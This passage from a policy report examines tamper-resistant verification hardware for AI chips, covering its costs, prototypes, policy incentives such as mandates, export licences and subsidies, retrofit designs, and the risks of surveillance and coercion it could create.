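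The guarantee processor can only verify claims, in which case the chip runs anything and its owner decides what to prove. It can also enforce rules, for example by halting any training run that exceeds the limit. The parties decide in advance who may change the rules, which could be anyone from the owner alone to a group of states that must all sign each update. To stop owners from ignoring updates, the processor could block any chip that has not installed one for three months. A new rule might then take up to three months to reach every chip.

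No chip can detect what people will do with its results. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, a model that searches a computer system for flaws does the same calculation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. The design is therefore better suited to limiting training than to preventing misuse.

### Cost and progress

Nobody knows what a flexHEG would cost, because nobody has built a complete one for a leading AI chip. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that buyers would tolerate paying 1–2% more in ordinary circumstances, 5% more if regulations required flexHEGs, and 20% more if political leaders strongly supported them. On a $30,000 chip, that is $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000.

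They also estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with nearby GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, while encrypting its traffic with its own memory would take 11%. An enclosure that contains the memory avoids the need to encrypt that traffic, because data would need encryption only when it left the enclosure.

The enclosure is probably the hardest part, because it has to keep attackers out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, though they can't say how much it would cost per device. Early versions might therefore use seals and cameras to reveal tampering rather than prevent it, which is enough if inspectors can visit.

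Commercial demand is already producing some tamper-resistant hardware. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that AMD has introduced chips that have a layer of sensors bonded to the main silicon and won't start if someone removes or damages that layer. AMD sells them for defence, infrastructure and finance, where customers fear physical attacks. They are not the large accelerators that developers use to train frontier models, so AMD's success doesn't show that the method would work with the heat those accelerators produce.

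*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a 2026 post by the start-up Lucid Computing, describes an 18-month project to fit verification devices to two servers with 16 H100s in total. The system will check where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model is loaded on them. This is a much better test than a company's own demonstration, because a government-funded institute will attack the system using a test plan that Lucid can't review in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

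One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from electricity use to within 10%. An owner who could always push that estimate 10% too low could hide the work of 10,000 chips in a data centre of 100,000. Lucid writes that the project will not produce a system fit for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a review in which the engineering company Amodo rates several parts of the field, including physical security and audits, as "not on track".

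Simpler mechanisms may be enough within one country, where an owner would struggle to hide a large effort to break them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends using the performance counters that chips already have for domestic rules and sealed guarantee processors for international ones. It also warns that a guarantee processor is a single point of failure, since breaking it would defeat every check that depends on it.

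### What each policy changes

Suppose a verification feature costs a chip company $600 per chip, of which $350 is engineering and parts and $250 is profit lost to rivals. Customers will pay $40 for it (*v*), the company avoids $60 of its own losses (*a*), and outsiders gain $2,000 (*x*). The company would lose $500 per chip by adding the feature, even though society would benefit. The table shows what each policy would have to do to close that gap.

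| Policy | Term it changes | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rule binding all sellers | *c* | The $250 of lost sales disappears, and the law compels companies to accept the rest |
| Common standard | *c* | Not enough alone, since sharing the design can save at most $350 |
| Government purchasing | *v* | Government buys a tenth of the chips and pays over $5,000 extra for each |
| Subsidy or advance purchase commitment | *c* or *v* | Over $500 per chip |
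| Liability and insurance | *a* | The feature cuts expected damages or premiums by over $500 per chip |
| Tax on compute | *a* | Over $500 more tax on a chip without the feature |
| Easier export licences | *v* and *a* | Approval becomes at least 2.3 percentage points more likely for a sale that earns $22,500 per chip |

The Chip Security Act is the nearest thing to a mandate in the United States. A mandate can force every company to install a design that later proves flawed, but lawmakers can reduce this danger by specifying the result rather than the method. The June 2026 text in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) lets the Commerce Department vary its requirements by region and company. It also requires the department to study possible improvements every year from the second year to the fifth, including their effects on performance and any new vulnerabilities. But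 the text doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so it is unlikely to lead to sealed enclosures soon.

With a common standard, designers know what to build and buyers know what to ask for. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes how to protect important models against very capable attackers. It calls for AI chips that keep a model safe even when someone has taken over the server, intercepted the cables or physically attacked the hardware. Companies can ignore a voluntary standard, and those that follow it may be the ones that were already careful. However, a standard also makes other policies possible. Petrie and colleagues point out that governments can't easily require tamper protection for AI chips without a suitable standard.

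Government purchasing could begin with agencies that already need high security. Petrie and colleagues suggest adding tamper protection and attestation to FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies. The British government plans to spend £250 million on specialised AI chips, according to its *A decisive shift to power British AI*, and could make verification a condition of some purchases. These sums are far smaller than the $720 billion or more that four American companies planned to spend in 2026, so a chip maker might simply build a special version for governments. It is less likely to do so if the feature is part of the main silicon, because designing a second chip costs far more than switching the feature off for customers who don't want it.

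Military buyers might refuse chips that an outsider can disable. *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, a marketing document from the security company Eclypsium, describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that aims to prevent any company or foreign adversary from disabling systems in military use without authorisation. A feature that only verifies claims would avoid most of this problem.

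Subsidies can pay for research that no single company would fund. IFP proposes a three-year public programme costing around $30 million, and Petrie and Aarne suggest $10 million to $100 million for a working version. $30 million spread over 4 million chips is $7.50 per chip. Later subsidies would be much larger, and taxpayers might pay rich companies for security those companies would have added anyway.

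An advance purchase commitment reduces that waste by paying only for results. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that supplied poor countries with a vaccine against pneumococcal disease. A government could similarly promise $600 for each of the first million AI chips with a feature that had survived a year of attacks by independent experts. It would spend nothing if every design failed, and $600 million if one succeeded. The difficult part is writing a test that a feature can't pass if it is useless in practice.

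Liability raises *a* by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software as well as physical goods, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists it among the laws that could make companies responsible for modified AI models. But a victim would struggle to prove that a missing chip feature caused a cyberattack, and a company can't pay more in damages than the company is worth.

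Compulsory insurance helps with the second problem, up to the amount that insurers can cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of American nuclear plants to carry insurance and to contribute to a common fund after a large accident, though it caps what they owe. Insurers could charge less for data centres with verified security, which would reward that security before any disaster. But insurers, like everyone else, would have to guess at the small probabilities of the largest catastrophes.

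A tax on compute would charge companies for the danger that each chip adds. In October 2025, Anthropic listed taxes on compute or on the tokens that models generate among ideas for dealing with AI's economic effects. Such a tax would raise revenue, but it would also fall on safety research and could push data centres abroad. Refunding the tax on verifiable chips would give companies a reason to choose safer ones, which a flat tax would not. States could create a similar incentive through tax breaks they already offer. Virginia, for example, exempts large data centres from sales tax on their equipment, which cost the state about $928 million in fiscal 2023. The state could limit the exemption to chips that meet a security standard.

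Export licences may be the strongest commercial incentive to build safer hardware. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). At $30,000 a chip and a 75% margin, each approval would be worth almost $800 million in gross profit to Nvidia, while adding a $600 feature to all 35,000 chips would cost $21 million. An approval is worth less when chips are scarce, because Nvidia could sell the same chips to other buyers.

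Governments could approve risky sales because the hardware looks secure. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that verifiable chips could reduce the need for broad export controls, but that officials would need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing ones. They think the chips are more promising for countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries, where the alternative might be a wider ban. Huizenga's text calls for Commerce to recommend where it could be more flexible with chips that have security mechanisms.

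These policies work best if public research and independent attacks on prototypes come first. A mandate for guarantee processors would fail in 2026 because companies have no tested design to install. The research and attacks are cheap, and they would show whether larger payments or a mandate made sense. Purchasing and export licences could then create the first demand for the processors.

### One careful seller is not enough

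In the example, a company that adds the feature alone loses $500 per chip. A rule requiring all sellers to add it would prevent the lost sales and cut the loss to $250 per chip, though the company may still oppose the rule.

Such a rule also increases *x*. A developer that wants to train a forbidden model will buy chips that can't report it. If four of five sellers add a guarantee processor, the developer will buy from the fifth, and the public gets little from the other four. The feature may be worth far more to outsiders when every chip has it. This is another reason one firm's effort can fail even if the firm is willing to lose money.

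Foreign rivals limit both effects, because a US law can't force Huawei to add a guarantee processor to chips it sells in China or Malaysia. Huizenga's text allows Commerce to waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and foreign chips without them are available in sufficient volume. To do so, it must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The waiver is reasonable, but it gives chip makers a reason to exaggerate Huawei's strength.

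Governments have more power over chips used at home than over exported chips. A rule for all large data centres in the United States would bind foreign sellers as well as American ones, and few American developers would move a $10 billion project abroad to avoid a 2% cost. Huizenga's text instead covers exports, where customers may have Chinese alternatives, and exempts chips in the United States, where the largest AI developers have most of theirs. This scope makes sense for catching smugglers but would do little to verify how American developers train their models.

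### Caliptra and the limits of cooperation

Chip makers can cooperate without a law. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia published the first specification of Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that stores the chip's identity, checks its firmware at startup and signs attestation reports. Any company can build Caliptra into its chips, and outside researchers can inspect the design. Google and Microsoft also buy chips from AMD and Nvidia, so they probably wanted to check every supplier's chips in the same way.

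Caliptra lowers *c* because each company no longer has to design and test this part alone. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending it, or a similar open design called OpenTitan, into a guarantee processor. That would take a lot of work, since Caliptra checks what a chip loads when it starts, not what the chip calculates over the next three months. The companies also had customers who wanted Caliptra, and far fewer would want a processor that reports to foreign inspectors.

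US antitrust law generally allows competitors to develop an open, voluntary standard. Courts weigh the standard's benefits against any harm to competition, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for registered groups. The legal risk rises sharply if companies agree to set prices, limit output, or stop selling chips that lack a feature. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, so chip makers could not count on public safety to excuse an agreement that restricted competition.

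Companies can also use standards to exclude rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring filled a standards meeting with their own supporters to vote down plastic pipe. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law. If Nvidia and AMD wrote a security standard that only their own chips could meet, a start-up could bring a similar case.

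Companies can avoid most of these problems by asking the government to make the rule. Competitors are generally allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that helps them, and each can then obey it without an agreement with the others.

### A harm that the industry did correct

Data centres can endanger the power grid, and chip makers and developers have already changed their hardware to reduce one of the risks. When developers train a large model, thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time, then use much less power while they exchange results. If 100,000 GPUs each use a kilowatt and drop to half that between calculations, the data centre's demand swings by 50 megawatts at every training step.

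On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Protective equipment in data centres switched them to backup power, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, reported in January 2025 that voltage and frequency had risen. Operators regained control of the grid without a blackout. The event alerted grid operators to the danger of large computing loads that all react together, although AI training did not cause it.

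In August 2025, Esha Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. They warned that swings in power demand at certain frequencies could damage grid equipment, and tested three remedies. Software can give GPUs extra work during quiet moments, the GPUs themselves can limit how quickly their power rises and falls, and batteries can smooth out the swings. The first two waste electricity, while batteries add cost and take up space.

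Nvidia had announced a related change a month earlier. The power supplies for its GB300 systems store energy when demand is low and release it when demand is high, and the GPUs ramp their power up and down gradually. Nvidia said this could cut peak demand from the grid by up to 30%.

In June 2025 Texas passed a law requiring facilities that draw at least 75 megawatts and connect from 2026 onwards to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their demand in an emergency. In September 2025 NERC recommended that grid companies study large computing loads more carefully before connecting them. The Texas grid operator also proposed that such facilities stay connected through brief voltage dips, which would address the problem seen in Virginia.

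This harm was easier to correct partly because engineers can measure it. A meter records the size of a power swing within a fraction of a second, so a utility and a developer can agree on a limit and check whether the developer stays within it. By contrast, no instrument measures how much a chip adds to the risk of losing control of AI.

The companies also risked large losses. An unstable supply can interrupt training, and a utility can refuse to connect a data centre that endangers its other customers. For a developer short of power, a delayed connection may cost more than the batteries. So *a* in the test for safety features was large even before the new rules. Customers also had no reason to object, since a smoother power supply reveals nothing about their work.

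Verification has no such natural gatekeeper, but governments could create one. An export agency can withhold chips until a company meets its conditions, just as a utility can withhold electricity. The comparison is limited, though, because a guarantee processor has to withstand an owner who is trying to defeat it, while a battery only has to handle problems that machines cause by accident.

### Chips already sold

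Adding a feature to new chips doesn't change the ones already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped being useful for frontier development. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the process would finish between 2030 and 2034. Better algorithms could keep older chips dangerous for longer.

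Retrofitting could be faster. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Data passing between servers already goes through this card, and another company can make the replacement without redesigning the AI chip. They think the work could take two to four years if it goes smoothly.

Other researchers would leave the servers unchanged and put separate devices on the cables. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices that make a digital fingerprint of all the network traffic. The owner keeps the data, and the inspector gets only the fingerprints. Later the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner has to put the matching data into a sealed computer that repeats the work and reports only whether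 that work broke a rule.

Random checks can catch even rare violations. If one job in a thousand is forbidden and an inspector checks 5,000 jobs at random, the chance of catching at least one is over 99%. This assumes that every job crosses a monitored cable and that repeating the calculation gives a clear answer. Cankaya warns that a mismatch could also come from a software fault or a random hardware error, so the parties would need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

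The amount of data that a device at the edge of the cluster would have to record looks manageable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second. A single H100 exchanges around 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory. A device at the edge has far less to record than one inside each chip, but it also captures less of what happens inside the cluster. The design is still a concept, although its parts exist.

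Cankaya wants a retrofit to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. For $3 billion of chips, those limits are $300 million and $30 million. These are goals rather than measured costs. The retrofit would also need guards, cameras and inspections to stop owners from moving the cables, and inspectors would still have to find any data centre that a government had kept secret.

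### Surveillance and coercion

A system that can prove a developer obeyed a treaty might also help a government watch its own citizens. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could expose trade secrets or help governments suppress legitimate activities. These risks depend heavily on what a chip reports. A signed statement that a training run stayed below a limit reveals little compared with a record of every question users ask.

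Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling compute could be abused. But they argue that determined states can already carry out extensive surveillance, and that a chip that only verifies claims gives them no new power to coerce anyone. The first argument is weak because governments tend to use surveillance more when it gets cheaper. The second is stronger if owners really can choose what to prove, but a government could make that choice meaningless by punishing those who refuse.

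Enforcement is more dangerous because if chips stop working without a new licence every three months, whoever issues the licences can threaten another country's hospitals and banks as well as its AI developers. Requiring several rival states to approve each rule would make such threats harder, though those states could still agree to use the system against a smaller country. Designers could also guarantee a minimum level of performance that nobody can revoke. Petrie and Aarne point out that if this guaranteed mode had a security flaw, fixing it would require the chip owners' cooperation.

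Verification alone can't stop a state that openly abandons an agreement, so its value depends on how much that state would gain before others respond. In a simple model, Petrie and colleagues find that an agreement can last if a state that breaks it has at most a 75% chance of winning the race that follows, the race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is less than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. A short calculation shows why. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing, breaking it is worth

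0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

which is about the same. If others detect the breach sooner and the chance of winning falls to 50%, breaking the agreement is worth only 0.68. Governments that believe these numbers could choose chips that verify claims and leave out the power to switch them off. A government that thinks the risk of catastrophe is 1%, or that winning is worth ten times as much as the agreement, would need a stronger reason to stay in.
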